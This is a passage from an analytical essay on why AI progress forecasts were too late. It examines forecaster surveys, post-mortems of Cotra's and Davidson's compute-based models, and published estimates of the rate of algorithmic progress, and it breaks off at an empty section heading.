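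On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% above it afterward. Respondents had been relying heavily on the latest score, and o3's score raised their forecasts a lot, even though it gave them very little information about how much compute developers would use in 2025.

### What slow forecasters thought would run out

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed record of forecasters' reasons. Experts wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in the first three surveys, and the paper compares the arguments of those who expected fast progress with those of experts who expected slow progress.

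In one question, forecasters predicted how far AI would advance by 2030. Those who expected fast progress pointed to rapid past gains from larger models, more data and more compute. They also cited METR's time horizons and the possibility that AI systems would improve themselves. Those who expected slow progress pointed to the cost of compute, a lack of good training data and, above all, energy, which one panelist called the "chief bottleneck". Others thought that language models could not improve much further without a new kind of architecture, or doubted that systems would become reliable enough for difficult work.

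Without being asked about training compute, the panelists who forecast slow progress said it would become too expensive. They knew the trend and expected it to slow. They may still be right about energy, since that question does not resolve until January 2031.

On FrontierMath, both sides talked mostly about mathematics and methods. Forecasters who expected fast progress thought language models suited mathematics because a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy to reward a model for being right. They also expected gains from inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to produce its answers. Forecasters who expected slow progress thought there was too little high-quality human mathematics to train on and that language models only copy patterns in words. Some doubted that companies cared enough about mathematics to keep improving their models at it.

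The slow forecasters commonly argued that the fastest progress was already over and scores were nearing the flat top of an S-curve. They may not have noticed that, if the S-curve was symmetrical, this implied a ceiling below 38%. Such a curve rises fastest halfway to its ceiling, and the best score the panelists saw was 19%. The best score passed 38% by the end of 2025.

One fast forecaster made the popular complaint that people can't think in exponentials. A slow forecaster, answering the same question, said that even bacteria eventually stop multiplying exponentially. Both had thought about exponential growth but disagreed about when it would stop.

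### Out-of-date starting figures

Some forecasts were low because their starting values were too low. XPT's question on chip prices referred participants to a Wikipedia article, and one team found that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on that article alone, which was out of date and left out the chips Nvidia sells for AI data centres, such as the H100. The team thought the difference in sources fully explained why its forecasts for 2024 varied so widely.

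The other exercises had similar problems with figures that their organisers supplied. AI Digest gave an old revenue figure, and some of the slower forecasts for SWE-bench Verified started from 55%, the score the survey first listed. LEAP told its panelists that generative AI assisted with 2% of American work hours, but a later version of the same research gave estimates with a midpoint of 4.1%.

A forecaster who starts at half the true level and predicts the growth rate perfectly will still end up at half the true outcome. A chart of training compute would not help, except on the chip question, where the error was itself about compute. To test how much this matters, organisers could give some forecasters a fresh figure and others an old one. A gap that stayed the same in percentage terms over longer forecasts would suggest that the starting figure was the cause, whereas neglect of compute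 growth should produce a gap that widens with time.

### Expecting trends to fade

A general expectation that things will stay roughly as they are doesn't describe XPT's participants well, because they overestimated how quickly hydrogen and carbon capture would improve. They were more cautious about AI, where several teams argued that high growth rates would come down.

LEAP's panelists knew that the length of tasks AI models could complete was growing, but they seem to have expected the growth to slow. When they were surveyed in April and May 2026, models could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but did not expect it to reach 8 hours until 2030. These forecasts imply growth of about 2.3 times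 in eight months, then roughly the same growth again over as much as four years.

Some panelists had pointed out in 2025 that time horizons were growing by a factor of four to ten a year. Even at fourfold growth, time horizons would reach 8 hours in mid-2027, but the median superforecaster said 2028. The medians show that people expected a sharp slowdown in a trend the panel had discussed. They come from two separate questions, neither of which has resolved, so they can't show that the experts were wrong. The near-term forecast already looks low, because before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

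The experiment proposed above, in which some forecasters see a chart of training compute before predicting benchmark scores, could distinguish this habit from compute neglect if the organisers added a group that saw only a chart of past scores. If forecasters neglect compute, the compute chart should improve forecasts more than the past scores do. If they don't extend trend lines, most of the improvement should come from seeing past scores. If they expect trends to fade, neither chart will help much.

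### Judging tasks by how hard they seem

Forecasters may also misjudge what a test requires. On OSWorld, the AI Digest benchmark of everyday computer tasks, pessimists thought models would need visual skills that language models lacked, but models can do much of the test without looking at a screen. Optimists thought more engineering effort would solve the remaining problems.

Compute grows by roughly the same amount for every benchmark in a given year, so a forecaster who ignores it should be too low on nearly all of them, while one who misjudges difficulty should be too high on some and too low on others. The AI Digest median forecasts missed in both directions, which looks more like misjudged difficulty. However, they cover only five benchmarks, and some may depend more on compute than others.

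### Following respectable opinion

A forecaster might also choose a number that won't look foolish. In the comments on *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* at Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that "social pressures and vibes" had largely settled the conclusion of Cotra's 2020 report in advance. On this view, if she had estimated faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted another input to keep the result respectable. The reader accused her of the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not of dishonesty. As evidence, the reader cited Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who had estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, because both later changed their minds in the same direction as the prevailing mood.

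A reply in the same thread argued against this. Cotra had used the only study of algorithmic progress available at the time, so she had little freedom to choose another figure, and rounding it up would not have fixed the forecast. The reader answered that she did have room to adjust, because her later update changed about five parts of the model and every change brought her dates forward. The reader also admitted that both researchers had updated before ChatGPT's release, which was when the public mood changed. This counts against the theory, but the rest of the exchange doesn't settle the matter.

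One of LEAP's questions makes deference hard to detect. It asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of progress in 2030, not how much progress they themselves expected by then. Someone who privately expects rapid progress but thinks their colleagues will remain sceptical would rationally give a low forecast.

The 2026 survey doesn't settle the question either. In 2025, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among those who answered again nine months later, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap between them. Superforecasters may have been following the experts, or both groups may have been reacting to the same new models.

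To test for deference, organisers could ask people what they think and what they believe respected experts think, then show some of them a revised expert view with no new facts. People who defer would change their answers, while people who had overlooked compute would have no reason to. Anonymity and payment for accuracy should also make forecasters less tempted to defer.

### How much a written reason proves

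The XPT quotations have a weakness as evidence against neglect because they come from questions about compute, which the teams therefore had to discuss. A team could have debated the cost of training runs and then forecast MATH scores without considering compute. LEAP's explanations are better in this respect because panelists brought up compute on their own, but they date from 2025, when the subject was far better known than at the time of the earlier misses.

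XPT's closing survey gives some idea of whether people used their compute forecasts. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the tournament's comparison with Epoch AI's forecasting model, put superforecasters' figures for spending and algorithmic progress into that model. The model gave a 53% chance that AI would transform the economy by 2070, meaning that world output in some year would be at least 15% above its previous peak. Asked directly, the superforecasters said 3.75%. The experts' figures implied 65%, but their direct answer was 16%.

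Most of the forecasters probably didn't accept the model's assumptions about how much compute such an AI would need. Some may have expected very capable AI without such rapid growth, since the superforecasters gave a 13% chance to AGI by 2070. Either way, much of their scepticism would have remained even with more accurate compute figures.

People may also write down a reason after choosing a number. Several of the lowest AI Digest forecasts for RE-Bench came with comments such as "this was a naive guess". Some of the highest were above 1.82, the highest possible average score across its tasks, which suggests that those respondents had not looked closely at how the test works. In one survey, LEAP offered $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations, and told panelists that on one question an important point few others had raised was likely to win. Such prizes are a good way to collect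 ideas, but they may reward an interesting reason over the real one.

Forecasters can also give the same number for different reasons. In LEAP's survey at the end of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters broadly agreed about where AI was heading but disagreed deeply about why. Some saw the rush to build data centres as a bubble, while others thought better AI agents would bring in enough revenue to justify it. A median forecast that turns out too low may therefore have several causes at once.

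Finally, many explanations are short, and experts' answers in LEAP averaged 92 words. A forecaster may leave out compute because they only extended past scores, or because they know the subject well and it seems too obvious to mention. A better test would use LEAP's individual records, which match each explanation to a forecast. Once enough questions have resolved, the institute could check whether panelists who mentioned compute growth were more accurate on benchmarks than those who mentioned only past scores.

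## Forecasting models built on compute trends

Unlike a written explanation, a published model shows how much each assumption affected the forecast. Ajeya Cotra published such a model in 2020 and Tom Davidson another in 2023, both for Open Philanthropy. Growth in training compute was a central input to each, so neither forecaster can have neglected it. Yet both models gave dates that now look late to many people. Cotra's median for transformative AI was 2050, and Davidson's central estimate for AI that could automate the whole economy was about 2040.

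Because the inputs are public, anyone can replace them with the actual growth rates and see which contributed most to the error. Both authors underestimated compute growth, but they were further off on algorithmic progress. Compute accounts for between a quarter and a half of the error in their growth rates, depending on which reconstruction is right.

### How Cotra's model works

Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AXRP's 2021 podcast interview with her, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describes her aim as a probabilistic model of when it will arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains her method, which starts from the human brain.

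Cotra first estimated how much computation a brain performs. She then asked how much training compute it would take to match a brain using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors:

- The lifetime anchor is all the computation a person's brain does over a human lifetime.
- The evolution anchor is all the computation that animals' brains did over the whole of evolution.
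- The genome anchor is a model that runs on as much processing power as a brain but has only about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has information.
- The neural-network anchor is a model with a brain's processing power and as many adjustable numbers as networks of that size usually have. It comes in three versions, because learning to plan over years should take more compute than learning to act over seconds.

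Cotra weighted the six anchors by plausibility and combined them into one probability distribution for the compute that transformative AI would need with 2020's methods.

The rest of the model is about how quickly developers could reach that amount. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years. She chose slower progress for the anchors that already implied a low requirement, because she thought they left less room for improvement. She also assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, and that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. After that, spending would double about every 2.5 years until it reached around 1% of the largest national economy, and then grow only as fast as that economy.

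For any year, the chance that someone can afford transformative AI is then the probability that

R ÷ A ≤ S × F,

where R is the uncertain requirement with 2020's methods, A is the algorithmic gain since 2020, S is spending on the largest run and F is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Multiplying both sides by A leaves R on the left and effective compute on the right, in the same form as the identity introduced earlier but without a term for run length.

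Cotra's best-guess inputs gave an 8% chance by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

### What Cotra expected companies to spend

The $1 billion forecast was bold for 2020. Cotra based it on the compute trend OpenAI published in 2018, the resources of companies such as Google, and excitement about deep learning. It turned out too high. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train.

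Her forecast of training costs was also high at the start. She thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, whereas GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. Part of the difference may be due to secrecy, because she was forecasting the largest run anyone had completed, including unpublished runs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes her guess that unreleased models were already two to eight times larger than the biggest published one.

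These forecasts implied that spending would grow from $20 million to $1 billion in five years, or 2.2 times a year. That was close to the actual growth from $4.6 million to $400 million, or 2.4 times a year. Cotra's accuracy on spending growth counts against using her as an example of compute neglect.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040. Several of her revisions were about compute. The chip she had originally assumed was out of date, and its replacement was two to three times as powerful. She had used rental prices, but large companies pay two to three times less. She had also assumed that developers would get a third of a chip's top speed, and they were now getting about half. Together these corrections raise the compute a developer could afford by a factor of 6 to 13.5. She lowered her estimate of near-term spending, because a fall in technology shares had made a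 $1 billion training run by 2025 seem a little less likely.

A factor of 6 to 13.5 moves the date by only two or three years. Under Cotra's assumptions about spending and prices, training compute grows about 1.7-fold a year after 2025, and effective compute, which includes algorithmic progress, grows about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, effective compute grows 6-fold in a little over two years and 13.5-fold in a little over three. Most of her ten-year revision must therefore have come from other parts of the model.

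### What Davidson added

Cotra's model estimates the year in which someone can afford the necessary compute. Davidson asked what would happen before then, when AI could do some jobs but not others.

His model links the effective compute of the largest training run to the share of the economy's tasks that AI could do, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. He counts a task as one AI could do if automating it would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. In his central case, going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes a 100-fold increase in effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes a further 10,000-fold increase. Automating every task would take about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022's methods.

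In Davidson's model, chips and software improve faster as AI takes over research tasks, which makes AI more capable again. Investment also jumps after what he calls "wakeup". Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten says in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that adding the possibility of self-improvement moved the median from 2053, in Cotra's model, to 2043.

Before these feedbacks begin, growth in the model is steady. Each year, world output grows 3%, the share of output spent on computing grows 19%, and the share of computing spent on the largest training run grows 55%. Spending on the largest run therefore grows by a factor of 1.03 × 1.19 × 1.55, or about 1.9, a year. Software efficiency grows more slowly, by a factor of about 1.24 a year, because research inputs grow 18% a year plus population growth and each doubling of inputs brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

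Davidson also built in a slowdown by capping the largest training run at 10% of the world's computing power, a limit the model reaches in about 2029. After that, training compute grows only about 25% a year on the original settings. The cap was a judgment about how much computing power one project could use, and it may turn out to be right.

### Two post-mortems

John Crox compared these assumptions with Epoch AI's data in his 2025 update of Davidson's model, and Alexander did the same in his 2026 post-mortem of Cotra's, drawing on Crox's work.

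Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x per year, but it grew 10.7x per year. They expected algorithmic progress of 1.3x per year, and the actual rate was 3.0x. The 1.3x figure fits Cotra's own assumption, since it corresponds to the compute requirement halving every 2.6 years.

Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 shows that they expected training compute to grow 2.77 times a year. The actual figure was 3.6. (It is a coincidence that the forecast for effective compute and the outcome for raw compute are the same number.) The share of the error that belongs to compute is then

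ln(3.6 ÷ 2.77) / ln(10.7 ÷ 3.6) = 0.26 / 1.09 ≈ 24%.

Algorithmic progress accounts for the other three quarters. Alexander thinks both models were close on spending and the price of computing, so the shortfall in compute comes largely from run length, which neither included.

Crox found a larger error in Davidson's model. Effective compute grew about 2.5 times a year in the original and about 12 times in Epoch AI's data. Dividing 2.5 by the software gain of 1.24 gives growth of about 2.0 times a year for training compute. His figure of 12 takes the bottom of Epoch AI's range for compute, which is four- to fivefold a year, and multiplies it by 3 for algorithms. Compute's share is

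ln(4 ÷ 2.0) / ln(12 ÷ 2.5) = 0.69 / 1.57 ≈ 44%.

With the top of Epoch AI's range, it comes to about half.

| Yearly growth | Alexander, expected | Alexander, actual | Crox, expected | Crox, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8× | 3.6× | 2.0× | 4–5× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× | 1.24× | 3× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× | 2.5× | about 12× |
| Compute's share of the error | 24% | | 44–51% | |

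Crox and Alexander give almost the same figures for algorithms but different figures for both forecast and actual compute growth. Their figures for actual growth differ because they use different Epoch AI estimates. Their forecast figures probably differ because of chip prices. Davidson's spending assumptions alone give growth of 1.9 times a year. Crox's total implies that chips become only about 6% cheaper to use each year, and he remarks that hardware efficiency improves very slowly under the original settings. If Alexander's total rests on similar spending growth, it implies an improvement of about 46% a year.

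Cotra assumes that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys 32% more compute each year. Using that rate in Davidson's model would lower compute's share to between 35% and 44%. Alexander's estimate of a quarter is therefore reasonable for Cotra's model, and a half is near the upper limit for Davidson's.

Both shares compare growth rates, so they ignore the starting point. A forecast that starts at the right level but has compute growing 2.77 times a year instead of 3.6 will be 3.7 times too low after five years. But Cotra started from a run costing $20 million, about four times what GPT-3 had cost, which makes up the difference. This may be why Alexander, replying to a reader, said that she had predicted the size of the largest 2025 run in FLOP almost exactly. By 2025, her error on algorithmic progress had grown to a factor of about 65, and it accounted for nearly all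 of her error in effective compute.

Compute may still account for more of the error than these figures suggest, because algorithmic progress in Davidson's model depends on research inputs, which include the compute that companies use for experiments. To reproduce a threefold yearly gain, Crox had to let research inputs grow 2.4 times a year, up from about 1.2. If inputs did grow that fast, much of the apparent error about algorithms was an error about investment in research. But Crox chose 2.4 to match the outcome, so it is not evidence that inputs grew at that rate.

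### Why the algorithmic figure was so low

Cotra said in the report that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. Her main source was the study showing that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers can aim directly at a narrow, well-defined test, and she expected progress towards transformative AI to be less direct.

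Her adjustment accounts for about three tenths of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0 on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the gap was already in the study, so her estimate would still have been much too low without the adjustment.

Some critics spotted the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted that the forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, though his main complaint concerned Moore's Law. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices. A range for algorithmic progress would have given more probability to early dates, and might have helped Cotra see where to spend more of her time.

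If any input was neglected here, it was algorithmic progress. That doesn't mean other forecasters made the same mistake, because few of them forecast algorithmic progress at all.

### Correcting one input at a time

Crox reran Davidson's model with each correction separately.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates for compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
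| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 when Crox recalculates it with Epoch AI's numbers. But the growth rates alone only get it to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from lowering the training requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². (Crox's headline date of 2030 is later than the last row because he averaged several scenarios, most of which assume that growth in compute and algorithms will slow.)

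To get the lower requirement, Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He then followed Davidson's curve up from that point to 100%. He considers this change more debatable than the new growth rates, and it depends heavily on the 2.5% estimate, which he thought could be from 1% to 10%.

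On this account, misjudging how capable AI would be at a given level of effective compute added more years to Davidson's error than misjudging growth did. A chart of compute growth would not have corrected the first error. If compute accounts for about half of the change due to growth rates, it explains on its own fewer than three of the roughly eleven years between 2040 and late 2028.

A simplified version of Cotra's model allows a similar exercise. It replaces her distribution with a single compute requirement, set so that her own assumptions reach it in 2053. Effective compute then has to grow by about 12.7 orders of magnitude from 2020. Her assumptions give 2.8 of these by 2025 and the rest at about 0.35 a year. The exercise is to correct one input, either only for the years up to 2025 or permanently.

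| Input corrected to Alexander's actual figures | Up to 2025 only | Permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2051 | 2039 |
| Algorithmic progress | 2048 | 2036 |
| Both | 2046 | 2032 |

Correcting Cotra's forecast for what happened up to 2025 brings its date forward by about seven years, and algorithms account for about three times as much of that shift as compute. The two are closer over the longer term because Cotra expected compute growth to slow after 2025. When her later growth rates are compared with Alexander's actual figures, compute accounts for nearly half of the error.

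The 2039 date from compute alone is unrealistic, however. If training compute grew 3.6-fold a year until then, a single run would cost well over $10 trillion, even if chips improved 40% a year and runs kept getting longer. Crox himself doubts that compute can keep growing at its current pace much beyond 2030. Correcting compute permanently makes sense only alongside faster algorithmic progress, which brings the date forward to before training becomes unaffordable.

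The algorithmic row also has a weakness, because a threefold gain every year until 2036 would cut the requirement by more than seven orders of magnitude, which may be more than any method can deliver. Cotra's full model also seems to respond less to algorithmic progress than the simplified version does. When *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lengthened the halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years as a check, the model's output barely changed. Alexander's claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close is therefore plausible, but nobody seems to have shown it with the full model.

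### Tournament forecasts in Cotra's model

The compute explanation is much better supported when the inputs come from XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians for prices, spending and algorithmic progress into Cotra's model and kept her distribution for the compute needed.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
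| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

With the superforecasters' figures, the median is about forty years later. Most of the delay comes from slower growth in spending, which doubles every 8.4 years instead of every 2.5, and a slower fall in chip prices, which halve every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5. Spending has the largest effect. The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, so algorithms can't account for any of the delay.

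This is the clearest case of low compute forecasts producing late dates, and it shows how much the model depends on those forecasts. Part of the difference in chip prices comes only from different definitions. But for anyone who accepted Cotra's framework and the superforecasters' view of spending, compute would be the main reason for the late date.

Few superforecasters seem to have been in that position. Even with their inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, compared with the 3.75% they gave when asked directly.

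Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who reviewed the comparison, argued that it missed the most important input, the distribution of compute needed. When he replaced Cotra's distribution with one he found reasonable and kept her other figures, the median came out at around 2030. Hadshar agreed that this input mattered more, but pointed out that the others still matter a great deal to anyone who shares Cotra's view of the compute needed.

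### Objections to the post-mortems

Alexander concluded that Cotra's approach was sound and that its forecast was off because of one bad number. One critic of his essay thinks this understates the approach's flaws. The critic argues that much of the recent acceleration came from inference compute, because developers found that models do better when they spend longer working on an answer. GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Progress continued anyway, which a forecasting model based on training compute could not represent.

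Eliezer Yudkowsky, who criticized Cotra's method when it was new, made a related point in reply to Alexander. He clarified that the forecast could fail without AI abandoning deep learning. Small changes within deep learning would be enough if they led to a better use of compute than the one Cotra had in mind.

Alexander answers that the shift to inference compute happened only around 2024 and was probably too small to matter over the roughly twelve orders of magnitude that the model covers. Another reader argued that the shift had given AI perhaps two years of progress almost for free, but that this gain could not continue for long because running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

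If the critic is right that some of the progress since 2024 came from neither larger training runs nor better training methods, then the shares calculated above cover only part of the error, and training compute explains less of the whole. But inference also uses compute, so someone could say that forecasters neglected compute in this wider sense, although hardly anyone who blames compute growth is referring to inference.

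The critic also objects to averaging over anchors that have little to do with AI. Most of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Alexander found that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result. The critic replies that an outlandish estimate should make us doubt the process that produced it, even if an opposite error cancels it out.

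This argument is about reliability and gives little evidence about which input failed, but it suggests why the error in algorithmic progress was so damaging. In a rough estimate that multiplies five quantities, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about five. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was also wrong by a little over a factor of two, but the error compounded every year and comes to a factor of more than 4,000 after ten years.

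A different objection is that it's too early to say the forecasts missed. Transformative AI has not arrived, so the 2050 forecast could still be right. Cotra's model gave an 8% chance that it would arrive by 2030, so its arrival by then would not refute the model. A reader of Alexander's essay made a similar point about Davidson, whose 2043 forecast may also prove right.

Alexander accepts that calling these forecasts wrong is a judgment call, but defends it on the grounds that the models predicted a path as well as a date, and the early part of the path is already known. That seems right for the growth rates between 2020 and 2025, which are the basis of the error shares. It doesn't work for the compute needed to train AI that could automate the economy, which nobody will know until somebody builds it. If that takes far more compute than Crox assumes, Davidson's date could turn out to be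 right even though his growth rates were wrong. Cotra has changed her mind about the date, but that doesn't resolve the question.

### A compute-aware forecast that looks early

Compute neglect does not explain the case of AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, in which AI companies automate their own research by 2027. The group tracked compute closely and published a separate forecast of it, but their own estimates in early 2026 put even the automation of coding later than the scenario does.

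If the AI 2027 scenario proves a year or two early, that error will be small compared with the ten years by which Cotra revised her median in 2022. But the comparison favors AI 2027, which looked only about two years ahead and had about five more years of progress to draw on.

Kokotajlo has said that Cotra's report was one of the main reasons he moved his forecast from around 2050 to around 2030, because he put different values into it. The two used much the same compute-centred framework but reached dates about twenty years apart. If overlooking compute were the usual reason for late dates, accounting for it should have brought their forecasts closer together.

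AI 2027 gives the compute explanation some support. People who followed compute closely did not all guess too low, and this group seems to have erred on the fast side. The support is limited, though, because a scenario describes a single path, usually close to the most likely year, and that year comes before the median when there is a long tail of later possibilities. The authors' median dates were later than the scenario's, so part of the apparent error comes from treating the scenario as a forecast when they considered it plausible but somewhat early.

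Their medians have since moved in both directions. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his co-authors define this as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in August. The model behind these forecasts uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, so the dates depend on measured AI capabilities as well as on compute growth.

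Cotra, who now works at METR, had a similar experience with the forecasts she published on 14 January 2026 of what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, including how long a software task it could complete. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering looked much too conservative. Few people have thought harder about compute growth than she has. At 3.6 times a year, training compute grows by only about a quarter in two months, far too little to make a full-year forecast look out of date.

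## Measurements of algorithmic progress

Crox and Alexander both put the actual rate of algorithmic progress at threefold a year, and their conclusions about Davidson and Cotra depend on that figure. The more slowly methods actually improved, the more of the error compute accounts for. Estimates published since 2025 range from about 1.6 times a year to 60 times, and the rate may depend on compute.

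### From a fixed target to a halving time

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by holding performance fixed. They choose a score on some test, find the least training compute with which anyone has reached it at each date, and see how fast that amount falls. If it falls by a factor of R over m months, then

halving time = m ÷ log₂ R.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI ran the AlexNet study that Cotra relied on. They trained later image classifiers only until they matched AlexNet's accuracy, and by 2019, seven years after AlexNet, the most efficient one needed 44 times less compute. That is about 5.5 halvings in 84 months, or one every 15 months. Hernandez and Brown reported 16 months because they fitted a trend to all their models instead of using only the first and last.

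The result depends heavily on the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an old method can usually reach an easy target if somebody gives it more compute, so newer methods seem to add little. A hard target may be out of the old method's reach at any realistic budget, and then better methods get the credit for almost all of the improvement. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that Hernandez and Brown's pace could vary by about a factor of ten between an easy target and a difficult one. AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, while people who forecast the best AI systems are asking about hard ones. Alexander makes this point about Cotra's source in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

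Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to image classifiers instead of picking one performance target. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction per year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives an 80% interval of roughly 1.8-fold to 6-fold per year.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same collections of text. They started from the scaling law behind Chinchilla, which predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and the amount of training text D, and let both count for more as methods improved:

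error = A / (N·e^(at))^α + B / (D·e^(bt))^β,

where t is the year and the other letters are constants to estimate. If a is 0.5, a model trained a year later behaves as if it had about 1.65 times as many parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b from better methods alone, and the halving time is ln 2 ÷ (a + b). Their median was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. This is about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to three.

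### Estimates since 2025

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models score near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 of them into one scale. It gives each of 179 models a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve in C − D, reaching 50% when the two are equal. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

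To get algorithmic progress from this scale, they wrote

C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, a year. The uncertainty is very large. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of four and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the researchers could not explain the difference. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the highest capability, the central estimate was nine.

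In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, returned to the simpler approach of fixing a target, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them. The median line implies a gain of 16 times a year, and his weighted average implies about 60.

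Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family show how such figures arise. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher on the benchmarks. A tenfold saving in that time is equivalent to about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and Scher notes in the full analysis that it costs more to use than the older one.

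In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found much smaller gains than the roughly 22,000-fold estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They retrained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together, the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding other people's estimates for better data and untested innovations still left the total under 100. When they extrapolated their results to the much larger training runs of 2023, the estimate rose to about 3,360, or a 2.1-fold gain per year.

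The newest measurement, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), combined typical model recipes with typical public collections of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying those gives 44, but the 2025 recipe and 2025 text together reduced it by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 per year. Gundlach and colleagues also found that improvements overlap. Multiplying their separate gains predicts a total of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9.

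| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | 2.5× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | METR time horizon | 3.5× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmarks, most capable models | 6× |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to match an earlier score, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |
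| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |

Ho reviewed most of this literature for Epoch AI and estimated algorithmic progress at about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He admits the guess might change from day to day. Even the low end of his interval is faster than the 1.3× a year that Cotra assumed.

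### Why the estimates disagree

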